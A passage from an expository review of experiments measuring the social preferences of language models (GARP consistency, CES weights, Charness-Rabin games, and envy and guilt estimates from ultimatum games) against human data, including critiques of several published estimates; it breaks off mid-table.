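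### Why the price has to vary

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had people choose between a larger total and a more equal one by making the same token worth different amounts to the two players. This conflict doesn't arise when a dollar given is a dollar received, because every division then has the same total. They recruited 176 people from economics courses, who divided 40 to 100 tokens in each decision, with each token worth 1 to 4 points to whoever received it. Most participants made eight of these decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. Each point paid 10 cents, and one randomly chosen decision counted for payment.

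Suppose a player has 100 points, each worth 1 if kept or 3 if given to the other person, and weighs the two payoffs equally (w = 0.5). The best choice then depends only on the curvature r.

| What the player wants | r | Points given | Player receives | Other receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | very negative | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| An intermediate outcome | 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| More weight on the total | 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 225 |
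| The largest total | 1 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

*Best choices at w = 0.5 when giving is cheap.*

If each point is instead worth 3 to the player and 1 to the other person, the order reverses. The player who wants equal payoffs now gives 75 points, the next two give 50 and 25, and the player who wants the largest total gives nothing. Someone who saw only one of these budgets could mistake a player who cares strongly about equality for a selfish one, or a player who cares about the total for an extremely generous one.

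Andreoni and Miller found that 40 of their 176 participants kept everything at every price, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever could get the most from them. After the researchers assigned everyone else to the nearest pattern, 47 percent of all participants were classed as selfish, 30 percent as equalising and 22 percent as maximising the total. On average, participants gave away 20 percent of their tokens when a token was worth three times as much to themselves, and 32 percent when it was worth three times as much to the other person.

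### Testing for consistency

A fitted weight describes a player only if some stable utility function could have produced the choices. Economists test this with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a player chose outcome A when B was affordable, GARP requires that the player never choose B when A would have cost less. The same rule applies to chains of choices, such as A over B and B over C. Choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with both payoffs could explain them.

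A player can violate GARP with just two choices. Suppose she has 100 points in each of two rounds. In the first, each point is worth 1 to her and 3 to the other person, and she gives away 10, so the payoffs are 90 and 30. In the second, each point is worth 3 to her and 1 to the other person, and she gives away 90, so the payoffs are 30 and 90. In either round, she could have reached the other round's payoffs with 60 points and used the remaining 40 to make both people better off, so no utility function that increases with both payoffs can explain her choices.

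The critical cost efficiency index, or efficiency score, measures how serious such violations are. If the researcher shrinks every budget to the same fraction of its size, the score is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The player in the example scores 0.6, and a player who satisfies GARP scores 1. Researchers often treat 0.95 as good enough. A perfect score doesn't require generosity, since someone who keeps every point in every round also scores 1.

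Only three of Andreoni and Miller's 176 participants scored below 0.95. This is informative because the test was demanding: among simulated players who chose at random, 78 percent violated the axioms on the eight budgets and 95 percent did on the eleven. In the last session, the researchers also fixed each player's number of tokens and let participants set the value of every point, from nothing to 10 cents. About 23 percent of participants were willing to reduce both payoffs, which no CES function can explain. Chen and colleagues did not include such choices, so their data cannot be used to detect envy.

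### The same budgets for GPT-3.5 and people

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each run had 25 budgets of 100 points. For each player, a point was worth a randomly drawn amount between 10 cents and a dollar. The researchers ran GPT-3.5-Turbo 100 times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at 0 the model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. The instructions told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and choose the solutions it liked most, unlike the plain assistant instruction in Mei and colleagues' study.

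GPT-3.5 also made 25 choices between two risky assets, 25 between money today and money in a month, and 25 between meat and tomatoes. These choices matter for interpreting its generosity.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 347 people from a representative US sample in July 2023 and randomly assigned them to three versions of the experiment, so only about 115 did the version used in the main comparison. Each participant received $6, and one in 30 also received a bonus based on one of their decisions. The sample is closer to the general public than the MobLab data, which come from students, but it is much smaller.

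In the social task, GPT-3.5's average efficiency score was 0.997 and people's was 0.967. The model satisfied GARP in 81 of 100 runs, compared with about 52 percent of people. Simulated players who chose at random averaged about 0.72, and almost all of them violated GARP.

GPT-3.5 also shifted away from a payoff more reliably than people did when its relative price rose. Chen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation between the relative price of the two payoffs and the relative amounts chosen, where −1 means that the player always shifts this way. The average was −0.951 for the model and −0.681 for people.

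### The fitted weights and what they predict

Chen and colleagues then fitted the CES function, leaving out runs and people with efficiency scores below 0.95. They fitted it both to all the choices pooled and to each run or person separately.

| | w, pooled | r, pooled | w, separate fits | r, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.265 | 0.330 | 0.249 (0.203) | −0.557 (3.439) |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.487 (0.019) | 0.525 (0.047) |
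| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.483 (0.032) | 0.519 (0.072) |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | 0.487 | 0.522 | 0.487 (0.025) | 0.521 (0.069) |

*CES estimates from Chen and colleagues, with their own-payoff weights converted to w. Brackets give standard deviations across people or runs.*

By these estimates, GPT-3.5 weighted the two payoffs almost equally, while people put about a quarter of the weight on the other person's payoff. The model's higher curvature also means its choices favored a larger total more strongly than people's did.

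The human curvature is hard to summarise because it is positive in the pooled fit but negative on average in the separate fits. Curvature has no lower limit, so a few people who nearly always equalise payoffs can greatly lower the average. For someone who keeps everything at every price, w is 0 and any curvature fits equally well. The standard deviation of 3.439 therefore overstates how much people differ in their attitude to equality, and the spread in w is a better guide.

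Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's parameters as slightly different from people's. The difference in points given away is small at some prices and very large at others. The next table shows the gifts that the pooled estimates imply and the average gifts by Andreoni and Miller's participants.

| Value of a point | Andreoni and Miller's participants | US sample, fitted | GPT-3.5, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
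| 3 to self, 1 to other | 20 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 to self, 1 to other | 23 | 18 | 48 |
| 1 to self, 3 to other | 32 | 27 | 75 |

*Points given away out of 100. The two fitted columns follow from the pooled w and r.*

The fitted model gives about as much as the economics students did when giving is expensive, but when giving is cheap it gives more than twice as much as they did and nearly three times as much as the US sample. A comparison at only one price could therefore have suggested either that the model is about as generous as the students or that it is much more generous.

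The predicted gift of 48 at equal prices is also higher than the $35 out of $100 that GPT-3.5 gave on average in Mei and colleagues' dictator game. Both studies used versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, but the prompts differed. So a weight estimated under one prompt may not apply even to a simpler version of the same game.

### How much the runs differ

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's preferences are much more homogeneous than people's. At temperature 0, this is partly a result of the setting, which suppresses random variation. The small differences that remain probably come mostly from the randomly drawn prices.

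The runs at higher temperatures are a fairer test. The standard deviation of w rose from 0.019 to 0.032 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.025 at temperature 1, but the human figure, 0.203, was still six to eight times as large. The spread in curvature grew by about half, a statistically significant increase. GPT-3.5 also failed to give a usable answer more often, in 4.7 percent of cases at temperature 0.5 and 9.8 percent at temperature 1, and the estimates exclude those cases.

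Even at temperature 1, these are repeated answers from one subject, as in Mei and colleagues' study. More random word choice probably would not reproduce the lasting differences between people.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to answer as eight kinds of decision maker: female, male, a young child, elderly, with an elementary school education, with a college education, Asian, and African American. The description made practically no difference to how much concern its choices showed for a stranger. The average w was between 0.487 and 0.489 for all eight, and the standard deviation within each description was between 0.020 and 0.023.

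The researchers contrast this with people, whose choices often vary with demographics. But in their human data, sex, age, education and minority status had no statistically significant effect on w. People of the same age and education differed widely, and GPT-3.5 did not reproduce that variation. A model could therefore match the human average for each demographic group and still not match the human distribution.

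Chen and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the CES function. They created 10,000 synthetic players, each from 25 choices drawn at random from different people, and did the same with choices from different runs of GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. In the social task, 99.8 percent of the players built from people's choices violated GARP, because they combined the choices of people who wanted different things. Only 26 percent of the players built from GPT-3.5's choices did.

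### A rule that fits equally well

GPT-3.5's estimates are close to w = 0.5 and r = 0.5, and this combination has a simple interpretation. Let k be the value of a point to the other person divided by its value to the player. At these parameters, the best choice satisfies y/x = k². If the player gives away g points out of 100, then y/x is also k·g/(100 − g). Setting the two equal gives

g/(100 − g) = k

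The player divides the points in proportion to the two exchange rates. If a point is worth 1 to the player and 3 to the other person, the player keeps 25 and gives 75. Anyone who followed this rule would satisfy GARP perfectly and have a fitted w of 0.5, even if they cared about neither person's welfare.

GPT-3.5's results on the other tasks suggest that it did something like this. Its fitted weight was 0.499 on tomatoes, as opposed to meat (curvature 0.491), 0.492 on the worse of the two asset returns (curvature 0.488), and 0.496 on the later payment (curvature 0.466). Caring equally about oneself and a stranger is different from liking meat and tomatoes equally, and there is no obvious reason for both to have the same curvature. People's weights varied much more between tasks, from 0.265 on the other person's money to 0.487 on the later payment.

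One practice answer that Chen and colleagues reproduce fits the rule exactly. Each point was worth 80 cents to GPT-3.5 if kept and 20 cents to the other person if given away, and GPT-3.5 kept 80 points and gave 20. The reason given in the answer was that keeping more points was in the model's best interest because they earned a higher return.

GPT-3.5 did not follow the rule exactly. In the social task, its pooled weight differs from 0.5 by about three standard errors, and its pooled curvature by about five. Still, the fitted gifts are within four points of the rule at all three prices in the table above. From these choices alone, we can't distinguish a nearly equal concern for both people from a habit of dividing points in proportion to the numbers in the question.

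### The same prices in different words

In the main version of the task, Chen and colleagues stated how many dollars one point would produce. In a second version, they stated how many points it took to produce one dollar, so "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar." The available outcomes were the same, so a player with stable preferences should have made the same choices.

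GPT-3.5's average efficiency score in the social task fell from 0.997 to 0.698, slightly below the 0.72 of players who chose at random. The correlation between relative prices and amounts went from −0.951 to 0.267, so on average the model now shifted towards whichever payoff had become more expensive. In a third version, where GPT-3.5 chose from 11 listed options instead of naming an amount, its score was 0.871 and it picked the extreme options more often.

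People were less sensitive than GPT-3.5 to these changes. On average across all four tasks, the new price wording lowered people's scores by 0.027 and GPT-3.5's by 0.154. Listing the options lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 0.147 and people's by 0.009, though the drop for people was not statistically significant.

GPT-3.5's choices varied widely across the practice prompts. It had kept 80 points and given 20 at one set of exchange rates, but it gave nothing at the same rates when the prompt stated the prices the other way round. When the prompt offered two outcomes from the same budget, it chose $40 for itself and $10 for the other person over $72 and $2, and wrote that it believed in fairness. These are single examples, but they range from giving nothing to dividing the points evenly.

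Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have split the points evenly when the price wording was unfamiliar, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in its training text. This can't be the whole explanation. A player who split the points evenly in every round would have scored 1, as would one who always equalised the payoffs, so GPT-3.5 must have switched between different kinds of answers.

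The researchers did not estimate preferences in the second and third versions because the choices were too inconsistent. They could still have calculated a w, but it would not have described a stable trade-off between the two people. The published w of 0.49 therefore applies to GPT-3.5 under one way of stating prices and may not describe how it divides money in general.

Studies of other kinds of choices also distinguish consistency from insensitivity to wording. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from investment choices and found that models were largely coherent about the economic content, but it treated their invariance to irrelevant features as a separate property. In people, too, consistency is only partly a general trait. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), the efficiency scores of 302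 shoppers were moderately correlated across risky, social and food tasks. But among 1,055 shoppers, scores in a risky-choice experiment were unrelated to the consistency of their supermarket purchases.

### Later models

Two years after the GPT-3.5 study, Wang and colleagues repeated the social and risk tasks with the four models they tested in the dictator and ultimatum games. They again used 25 budgets and 100 runs per model, but normally asked one question at a time and included the earlier answers in the conversation. In other versions, they put all 25 questions in one prompt or offered 21 options for each budget.

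| Model | One question at a time | All 25 at once | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

*Average efficiency scores in the social task, from Wang and colleagues. People in the 2023 experiment averaged 0.967.*

The two large models were almost perfectly consistent in every version, so listing the options did not cause the problem it had caused for GPT-3.5. The two small models still had trouble with listed options and did even worse when they answered all the questions together. Wang and colleagues did not test the alternative price wording, which had caused the largest drop for GPT-3.5 in the social task, so it is unclear whether the larger models would have handled that change as well.

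Listing the options can also prevent arithmetic errors. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied GARP to moral survey questions and had models choose from 100 valid answers, because they often miscalculated when they had to satisfy a budget constraint themselves. A low score can therefore reflect trouble with the answer format or the arithmetic as well as unstable preferences.

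Personas often changed the models' choices in the dictator and ultimatum games, but they had no significant effect on the efficiency score of any of the four models. This is possible because a player can become much more or less generous and still be perfectly consistent. Wang and colleagues' scores show that the large models' choices could come from a stable utility function, but they do not measure how much weight that function gives to the other person.

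Researchers still use budget-set tasks with newer models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two such tasks among its fifteen tests.

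## Choosing between two fixed allocations: the Charness-Rabin games

In Charness and Rabin's dictator games, the player chooses between two fixed allocations rather than from a budget set. Each choice shows only which side of a cut-off the player's weights fall on.

John Horton, an economist at MIT, gave six of these games to GPT-3 models in 2023. He and Benjamin Manning later used the same games to build simulated players whose choices resemble people's. Neither study estimates ρ, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff when ahead, or σ, the weight when behind. Rough bounds from the cut-offs suggest that GPT-4o without a persona has a ρ of at least 0.5, compared with Charness and Rabin's human estimate of 0.42.

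### The six games and their cut-offs

Charness and Rabin ran seven two-person dictator games, two of which had the same payoffs. 100 units of lab money were worth a dollar in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

| Game | First option | Second option | People choosing the second | Weights that favor the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk29 | 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | 69% of 26 | σ ≥ 0 |
| Barc2 | 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | 48% of 48 | σ ≥ 1/15 |
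| Berk23 | 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | 0% of 36 | σ ≤ −1/3 |
| Barc8 | 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | 33% of 36 | 3ρ + 2σ ≥ 1 |
| Berk15 | 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | 73% of 22 | ρ ≥ 0.2 |
| Berk26 | 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | 22% of 32 | ρ ≥ 0.5 |

*Payoffs to the chooser and then to the other player, with choice shares from Charness and Rabin. The last column follows from their utility function.*

In Barc2, the chooser can give up 25 to raise the other player from 400 to 750. The equal option is worth 400 whatever the weights are. The unequal option puts the chooser behind, so it is worth (1 − σ)·375 + σ·750, or 375 + 375σ, which is at least 400 if σ is at least 1/15. An inequity-averse player has a negative σ, so they would never choose the unequal option. About half of the participants chose it, both in Barcelona and in a repeat with 32 people in Berkeley.

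In Berk29, where the same kind of help cost the chooser nothing, 31 percent still refused to give it. Charness and Rabin regard this as the strongest evidence of difference aversion in their data. They also point out that difference aversion is easiest to find here, because when the chooser's own payoff is the same either way, even a very slight dislike of being behind decides the choice.

Everyone in Berk23 took the 200, so their σ was at least −1/3, which means an envy parameter α of at most 1/3. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt chose to match behavior in ultimatum games, 70 percent of people have a higher α and would have taken nothing.

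Two games put bounds on ρ. In Berk15, 73 percent of participants gave up 100 to bring the other player up to their own level, but in Berk26 only 22 percent gave up 400 to do so. Taken at face value, these shares imply that about half of people have a ρ between 0.2 and 0.5, but different people played the two games, and some may have chosen carelessly.

The order of the options in these games can make a language model's position bias look like a social preference. The first option always pays the chooser at least as much as the second, so a model that always picks the first option looks selfish. A model that tends to pick the second looks efficiency-minded, because that option has the larger total in four of the five games where the totals differ, all except Berk23.

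### GPT-3 with and without a persona

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, the most capable GPT-3 model at the time, and the weaker text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001. Each model played without a persona and with each of three persona prompts, which said it cared only about fairness between the players, only about their total payoff, or only about its own payoff.

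Without a persona, text-davinci-003 chose the larger total payoff. Horton compares it to a social planner maximizing payoffs, but much less generosity would produce the same choices. A player who makes no errors and has the same weight w in both positions chooses the larger total in all five games where the totals differ, as long as w is above 0.2. Charness and Rabin's single-weight estimate for people was 0.21. So the model's choices in these games fit a player with average human generosity who makes no errors just as well as they fit one who counts both payoffs equally.

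The persona prompts changed the choices of text-davinci-003 in the expected directions:

- **Own payoff:** the model took the larger payoff for itself every time. In Berk29, where its own payoff was the same either way, it gave the other player 750 instead of 400.
- **Total payoff:** it always chose the larger total.
- **Fairness:** it chose the smaller gap in every game except Berk23, where it accepted 200 against 800 over an equal outcome of nothing for both.

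The weaker models almost always chose the first option, whatever the persona, except for one that always chose the second option when it had no persona. Because of the games' layout, Horton could not tell whether the usual choice reflected selfishness or the order of the options.

The study compares choice shares and does not fit parameters of a utility function. It roughly estimates that the mixture of the three personas that best matches people is about 15 percent fair, 32 percent efficient and 52 percent selfish. This mixture does not capture how people respond to the price of helping. It predicts that about 48 percent will choose the second option in each of Barc8, Berk15 and Berk26, because only the selfish persona chooses the first. The human shares were 33, 73 and 22 percent. Many people will pay 100 to help someone who has less but won't pay 400, and none of the three personas behaves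 like that.

A model might also reproduce human results because they were in its training data. Horton checked this by asking text-davinci-003 what percentage of Charness and Rabin's participants chose the first option in four of the games. Its answers were 59, 57, 43 and 16 percent, while the correct figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. The model evidently could not reproduce the correct figures, though it may still have learned the paper's general findings.

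The payoffs in the paper's worked example don't match any of the six games, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the games. In the example, the chooser can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave the other player 700. The paper describes the second option as giving up 100 so that the other player gains 400, which fits Barc8 but not the printed payoffs.

A later revision of Horton's paper covers dozens of models and keeps the original dictator-game figure in an appendix. It warns that researchers can easily try prompts until one gives the result they want, and recommends repeating each experiment with varied wording and publishing the code. It also advises against using a model without added instructions as a stand-in for people, and suggests matching the simulated players to existing human data.

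### Fairness and reciprocity in GPT-4

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) adapted classic laboratory experiments for GPT-4, including tests of the social preferences that Charness and Rabin studied. The model reasoned step by step before answering, and Leng and Yuan used economic modelling, regressions and summaries of its explanations to examine what influenced its choices.

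They conclude that GPT-4 puts more weight on fairness than people do, rewards cooperative behaviour less, and retaliates strongly against behaviour it interprets as harmful. It also treated members of its own group differently from outsiders. Their summary gives the direction of these differences but no values of ρ and σ to compare with the human estimates.

People hardly reward kindness in Charness and Rabin's games either, so the finding about rewards should be compared carefully with human behavior. In some versions of Barc2, the other player first passed up an outcome that would have left the chooser with nothing. Only 38 or 39 percent of choosers then gave up 25 to help, compared with roughly 50 percent when nobody had moved first.

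People responded much more strongly to unkindness. When the other player had passed up 550 for each of them, only 7 percent of choosers in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley made the same sacrifice. Charness and Rabin use the term "concern withdrawal" for this tendency to stop helping someone who has shown no interest in a fair outcome. Whether GPT-4's retaliation departs from human behaviour therefore depends on whether the model only withdraws its help, as many people do, or also pays to reduce the other player's payoff, which few people do.

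The step-by-step instruction may also have contributed to GPT-4's apparent concern for fairness, although when Mei and colleagues asked for an explanation, GPT-3.5 gave more but GPT-4 did not.

### Fitting three agents to human choices

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tried to make a model's choices vary as people's do. They worked with GPT-4o and built a mixture of three agents, each of them the same model with a different persona prompt. The prompt rated the agent from 1 to 10 on efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. The researchers fitted the mixture as follows:

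1. They drew five random sets of ratings for the three agents and had each agent answer each of the six dictator games 30 times.
2. They measured the average absolute difference between the agents' and people's shares of first-option choices. A value of 0 would be a perfect match.
3. They used Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, to pick 15 more sets of ratings.
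4. They kept the set with the smallest error.

The best set had one agent rated 7 for efficiency, 10 for self-interest and 10 for inequity aversion, a second rated 3, 1 and 3, and a third rated 1, 10 and 2. These ratings are instructions and cannot be converted into ρ and σ. The effect of a 10 for self-interest depends on how GPT-4o interprets it, and the first agent's instructions pair it with a 10 for inequity aversion.

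| Games | GPT-4o alone | Fitted agents | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 | – |

*Average absolute difference from human choice shares, from Manning and Horton. The coin-toss column follows from the human shares in Charness and Rabin.*

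Only GPT-4o had a large error in the dictator games, because it chose the second option almost every time. A player who chose the second option in every game except Berk23, and took the 200 there, would have an error of 0.425, close to the reported 0.42. If GPT-4o played this way, its σ is at least 1/15, and its ρ is at least 0.5 because it gave up 400 to split evenly in Berk26. A selfish player who helped the other player only when it was free would have come closer to the human shares, with an error of about 0.35.

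The fitted agents more than halved GPT-4o's error, but choosing by coin toss in every game would have given an error of 0.23, which is nearly as low. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from making the answers less uniform. Horton's rough mixture of three GPT-3 personas fits the same six games better than the GPT-4o agents, with an error of about 0.16. The optimizer tried only 20 of about a billion possible sets of ratings, so a longer search might have found a better match.

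The two-stage games are a better test because the researchers had not used them for fitting. In these games, the first player either takes a fixed outcome or lets the second player choose between two others. The fitted agents came closer to people than GPT-4o alone did in 31 of the 40 decisions. As second players, their error was 0.15, well below the 0.27 for a coin toss. But these decisions were only partly new, because in 13 of the 20 games the second player chose between the same two outcomes as in one of the dictator games, and only the first player's earlier option was different.

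Manning and Horton also repeated the procedure with irrelevant traits: how much the agent liked the television show *New Girl*, how passionate it was about taxidermy, and how well it could swim. No set of ratings in the search matched people better than GPT-4o alone did, even on the six games used for fitting. In the two-stage games, 32.5 percent of these agents' decisions were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o alone, 22.5 percent were further away, and the rest were no different.

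This failure is weak evidence for Manning and Horton's view that the traits should come from economic theory. An instruction about swimming gives a model little reason to divide money differently, and agents that all answer alike cannot reproduce a population whose choices differ. A harder test would use traits that change the choices but come from a mistaken theory of why people share.

For the three-player games, the researchers wrote new payoffs and registered the agents' ratings before collecting any human data. They then recruited 494 people through the online research platform Prolific. In one game, the chooser could take $1.00 and leave the other two players $0.75 each, or take $0.50 and leave them $1.00 each. The fitted agents' error was about a fifth lower than GPT-4o's alone, while the agents with irrelevant traits had an error of 0.264, slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

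In seven of the eight games, people split fairly evenly between the two options, and in the eighth they all chose the same one. A coin toss would match the human shares more closely than the fitted agents do if the shares in those seven games were, on average, within about 16 percentage points of 50%.

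## Envy and guilt estimated from ultimatum bargaining

An ultimatum responder can refuse an offer, unlike the other player in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, so the ultimatum game can reveal envy as well as guilt. Two studies have used it to estimate both Fehr-Schmidt parameters for chat models, and each reports less envy and more guilt than in people.

The envy result depends on which human average the models are compared with. The guilt result is less reliable because its formula gives a higher guilt score to proposers who offer less. People would score higher on guilt than any model in the larger study by the same formula.

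### What each role can identify

The lowest offer a responder accepts gives the envy parameter α through the threshold formula. A proposer's offer is harder to interpret because it can reflect guilt, fear of rejection, or both. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half regardless of how likely they think rejection is, but one with a lower β may also offer half if the risk of rejection is high enough. An offer below half therefore shows that β is at most 0.5, but an even split is consistent with any β.

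In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011), 61 participants played both roles with a £20 pot. Responders rejected low offers so often that offering half was most profitable, earning £10 compared with an average of £9.00 to £9.60 for offers of £6 to £9. A selfish proposer who knew this would have offered half, just like a proposer with strong guilt, so an offer of half doesn't distinguish the two.

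The researchers therefore estimated guilt from a modified dictator game. The dictator chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other player, and an equal payoff of £x each, for every x from 0 to 20. The first option has a utility of 20 − 20β and the second has a utility of x, so a dictator who is indifferent between them has

β = 1 − x/20

Someone who would give up the £20 for £5 each has a β of 0.75, and someone who would give it up only for at least £15 each has a β of 0.25.

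The same people's ultimatum offers were only weakly related to their guilt. All 33 participants with β above 0.5 were predicted to offer half, but only 18 did, as did 11 of the 26 with a lower β.

### Six models and a reversed formula

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine chat models on the ultimatum game and kept the six that correctly calculated both players' payoffs in more than 80 percent of answers: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B. The pots ranged from $2 to $10, offers had to be in whole dollars, and each model answered 100 times per setting at temperature 1. The paper reports 56 game settings alongside the fitted parameters, the same number as in its gambling experiment, but 10 in the appendix that describes the ultimatum data.

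They estimated the parameters as follows:

1. For the responder, they found the smallest offer s that the model accepted more than half of the time in a pot of P, and calculated α = s/(P − 2s).
2. For the proposer, they calculated the average share of the pot that the model offered and subtracted it from 1 to get β.
3. They repeated both calculations 50 times on random samples of the answers to see how much the estimates varied.

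Ross and colleagues take both formulas from Blanco and colleagues, but as they use it, the second does not measure guilt. In the modified dictator game, x is the lowest equal payoff that the dictator will accept, so a low x means strong guilt. Ross and colleagues replace x with the ultimatum offer, but a low offer means weak guilt. Their formula therefore assigns the maximum guilt of 1 to a proposer who offers nothing and zero guilt to one who gives everything away.

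| Proposer | Average offer | Standard deviation within a pot | 1 − offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 21% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 2% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 17% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 4% | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 6% | 0.44 |
| People | 40% | – | 0.60 |

*Average offers from Ross and colleagues for the models and from Blanco and colleagues for people. The last column follows from the offers.*

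Ross and colleagues concluded that the models have more guilt than people by comparing them with the values Fehr and Schmidt assumed, which have a mean of 0.315. But Fehr and Schmidt did not calculate guilt with this formula. It would give the participants in the bottom row a score of 0.60, although their choices in the modified dictator game gave a mean of 0.47.

All six models were more generous proposers than these participants, but their offers don't show why. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 offered close to an even split, which is consistent with any amount of guilt.

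The envy formula does measure what it is supposed to. Ross and colleagues show the envy estimates only in a chart. They describe the estimates as lower than those for people because the models generally accepted lower offers. They left Llama 2 13B out of the chart because it rejected every offer. No finite α fits that behavior, since a Fehr-Schmidt responder always accepts an even split.

Changing the answer format significantly affected only GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers, and setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly change any model's strategy. The researchers could not rule out that the models had memorised answers from published experiments.

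### Does Gemma accept any positive offer?

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) repeated the exercise with Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. They used the same range of pots and again collected 100 answers per setting. They estimated envy at 0.454 and guilt at 0.542, and they report that Gemma accepted any positive offer.

That description is inconsistent with the envy estimate. By the threshold formula, a responder with α = 0.454 requires about 24 percent of the pot and would turn down $2 out of $10. A responder who accepts any positive amount has an α at or near zero.

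The whole-dollar offers may explain part of the gap, because a responder who accepts $1, the smallest positive offer, gets a much higher envy estimate when the pot is small. For this responder, the formula gives α = 1/(P − 2), which is 0.125 for a $10 pot, 0.5 for a $4 pot and 1 for a $3 pot. It is undefined for a $2 pot, because $1 is half.

Accepting $1 from a pot sets only an upper limit on α, and the largest pot gives the lowest limit. If Gemma accepted $1 from every pot, its α was at most 0.125, about a quarter of the published estimate.

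Gemma probably rejected some $1 offers. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male and female names, the average threshold was about $1.50. A threshold of $1.43 in a $6 pot, the middle of the range, would give an envy parameter of almost exactly 0.454.

The guilt estimate appears to have the same problem as in the earlier study. The researchers calculated it from the average offer, and the reversed formula gives 0.542 for an offer of 45.8 percent. In the runs with named players, Gemma offered between 46 and 48 percent.

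### Which human average?

Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma's envy as substantially lower than people's, citing typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0. It is also little more than half the mean of 0.85 implied by Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. But it almost exactly matches the human mean of 0.467 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Gemma's guilt estimate of 0.542 is well above the human mean in both sources, which is 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution and 0.331 in the meta-analysis.

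The best comparison for an ultimatum responder is with other strategic games, where a rejection can also be retaliation. The raw estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected from such games have a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.30, because a few very high estimates pull the mean up. Gemma's 0.454 is below the mean but above the median. Whether the model has less envy than people therefore depends on which average is used, even when the type of task is the same.

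Gemma's guilt parameter is higher than its envy parameter. The same is true of many people, including 23 of the 61 in Blanco and colleagues' experiment, where the two parameters were uncorrelated. Corazzini and colleagues nonetheless describe Gemma's result as a reversal of the usual human pattern.

There is broader evidence that models rarely reject offers. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues, 2025) tested 4,166 people and 17 open models, which were prompted with personalities ranging from least to most selfish. As responders, the models accepted 75 to 92 percent of offers. More selfish people punished proposers more, but prompting models to be more selfish had little effect on how often they rejected offers, or even made them reject fewer.

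### Separating guilt from fear of rejection

Researchers can learn how much of an offer is due to fear of rejection by having the same player also act as a dictator. If a proposer's preferences depend only on the two payoffs and they expect larger offers to be accepted at least as often, they should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, because the risk of rejection then gives them no reason to offer less.

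In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected 150 answers per condition.

Only five models offered more when the other player could reject the offer: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. A model with stable preferences over the two players' payoffs and ordinary expectations about responders would not do this, so fitting a β to the ultimatum offers of these five would be misleading.

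DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a model making offers to avoid rejection. It almost always gave nothing as a dictator. As a proposer it most often offered a single rupee, but it frequently offered more, and in its written reasoning it considered how little it could offer without being turned down. A formula that estimates guilt from its more generous offers would instead measure its expectations about the responder.

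### Stakes and opponents

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the size of the pot from $10 to $10,000, whether the responder was a person or another AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a person. Each model answered about 50 times in each condition. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied envy (α) |
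|---|---|---|---|
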